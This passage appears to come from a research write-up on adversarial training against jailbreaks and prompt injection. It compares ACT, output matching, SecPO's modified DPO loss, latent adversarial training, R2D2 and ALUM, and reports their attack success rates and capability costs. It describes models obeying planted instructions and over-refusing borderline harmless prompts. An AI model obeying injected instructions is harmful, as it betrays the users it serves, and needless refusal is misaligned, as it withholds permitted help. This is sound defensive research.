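| GPT-OSS 20B | 83.1 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.3 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 88 | 57 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 97 | 15 | 0 |

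ACT lowered MMLU by 2.7 to 7.9 points, with an average of five. Matching outputs lowered it by less than two points on average but usually gave weaker protection. On GPT-OSS, the two methods were equally robust, both reducing attack success to 1%, but ACT lowered MMLU by 7.9 points and matching outputs by only 2.4.

That ranking didn't hold when Shah and colleagues used the same two methods against prompt injection. On GPT-OSS, matching outputs lowered MMLU by 10.7 points and ACT lowered it by 8.2. On Phi-4-reasoning, matching outputs cut accuracy on ordinary classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

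These results matter for forecasting because few measurements exist for reasoning models. ACT is a different method from latent adversarial training (LAT), but it also changes activations to make a model refuse. Its losses are larger than the zero to three MMLU points that seemed a sensible first guess for LAT on ordinary chat models, so a forecast for a reasoning model should allow for a larger loss. The jailbreak experiments measured usefulness only with MMLU, so they don't show whether over-refusal also increased.

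### Training on text attacks instead

A developer may also train without perturbing the model's internal activations. SecPO defends against prompt injection by training on text attacks, and its developers report no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. For each training example, a language model writes and improves planted instructions, and the training uses the strongest of 240 attempts.

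The other part of the method is a change to DPO, the training loss of the best earlier defence. DPO keeps the new model close to a reference model, normally the original one. With an injected prompt, however, the original model tends to obey the planted instructions, so staying close to it preserves the weakness. The developers' solution is to ask what an ideal model would do. It should respond to an injected prompt exactly as the original model responds to the same prompt without the injection:

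$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})=\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has the ideal model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute because the developers inserted the injection themselves. If $y_w$ is the good answer and $y_l$ the answer that obeys the injection, the new loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$m=\beta\big[G_\theta(x_{\text{injected}})-G_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{clean}})\big],\qquad G(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

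Here $G$ measures how strongly a model prefers the good answer, and $\beta$ is a weight.

The only difference from DPO is that the original model sees the clean prompt. This changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. Examples on which the injection strongly influenced the original model get more weight, and the difference grows during training. At the start, the new loss can at most double an example's gradient. Once the DPO version of $m$ reaches 5 on an example whose injection also shifted the original model's preference by 5, the new loss gives that example about 75 times the gradient that DPO would. By then, DPO has almost stopped training on the example because the model already does much better than its vulnerable reference.

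With Qwen3.6 27B, an attacker who made 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against the earlier defence. The text attacks and the new loss each contributed to the improvement.

Tests on Llama 2 7B give no sign that training on text attacks preserves more usefulness than training on latent ones. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, which trains on text attacks to improve refusal. The R2D2 model answered 93.8% of harmless requests and scored 56.9 on MT-Bench, while the LAT model answered 96.2% and scored 58.6. These differences are within the margin of error. R2D2 also needed over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as LAT.

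The training target more likely explains why SecPO reduces capability so little. Removing an injection leaves an ordinary task, which the original model usually answers helpfully, so every attacked example also trains the model on its normal work. Jailbreak examples don't provide this practice, because removing the jailbreak leaves a harmful request that the model should refuse.

The original model is also a less reliable guide to which requests to refuse. For latent training, the equivalent rule would be to answer a perturbed harmful prompt as the original model answers the unperturbed one. But Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from unmodified Llama 3 8B to each of 100 plain harmful requests, and the model gave at least one harmful answer to 33 of them. Copying the original model would preserve that weakness, just as a KL penalty preserves its refusals of borderline harmless prompts.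 A developer could correct the worst targets by hand, but deciding what the model should do on borderline requests is harder.

### When adversarial training improved clean performance

Adversarial training doesn't always make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used it to improve BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Their method, ALUM, perturbs the token embeddings and penalises any change in the model's prediction:

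$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second uses the model's own prediction on the clean input as its target, instead of the label $y$. Liu and colleagues found that this works better when labels are unreliable. In BERT's training, for example, only the missing word counts as correct, even when another word would fit equally well.

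One model trained normally for 500,000 steps and then with ALUM for another 500,000. The comparison model trained normally for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. The table gives results on two sets of SQuAD reading questions and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and the MNLI figures are accuracies in percent.

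| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM in the second half of 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

ALUM improved all three scores even after allowing for the extra training time. The models also did better on datasets designed to mislead them.

In image recognition, Xie and colleagues reported a similar gain in 2020 with AdvProp. This method trains on clean and perturbed images but gives them separate normalisation layers, so that the unusual statistics of perturbed images don't affect how the network processes clean ones.

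In both cases, the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. In refusal training, this is true only while the perturbation is too small to produce the activations of a harmless request. ALUM's perturbations were much smaller than the 0.05 that Fu and Wang allowed, although embeddings in different models aren't on the same scale. ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, so a token in this BERT model, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, could move by at most about 0.0003.

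Refusal training also uses clean examples alongside attacked ones. The main difference is that ALUM perturbs the text from which the model learns its general abilities, while latent adversarial training perturbs only harmful prompts. With ALUM, becoming less sensitive to small changes can therefore improve general abilities directly. With latent adversarial training, any similar benefit would probably appear as better recognition of unusual harmful requests, and there is no reason to expect better mathematics. Latent adversarial training also normally uses the same weights for clean and perturbed prompts, without AdvProp's separation.

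One could get closer to ALUM's conditions by adding very small perturbations to the harmless prompts and training the model to keep its original answers. Raghunathan and colleagues found that image classifiers needed both clean and perturbed unlabelled examples, which gives some reason to try this. The perturbation radius would have to be small enough that a borderline harmless prompt doesn't resemble a harmful one, and the extra attack steps would slow training. Comparing this method with a KL penalty on clean prompts alone would show whether ALUM's gains carry over to a chat model.
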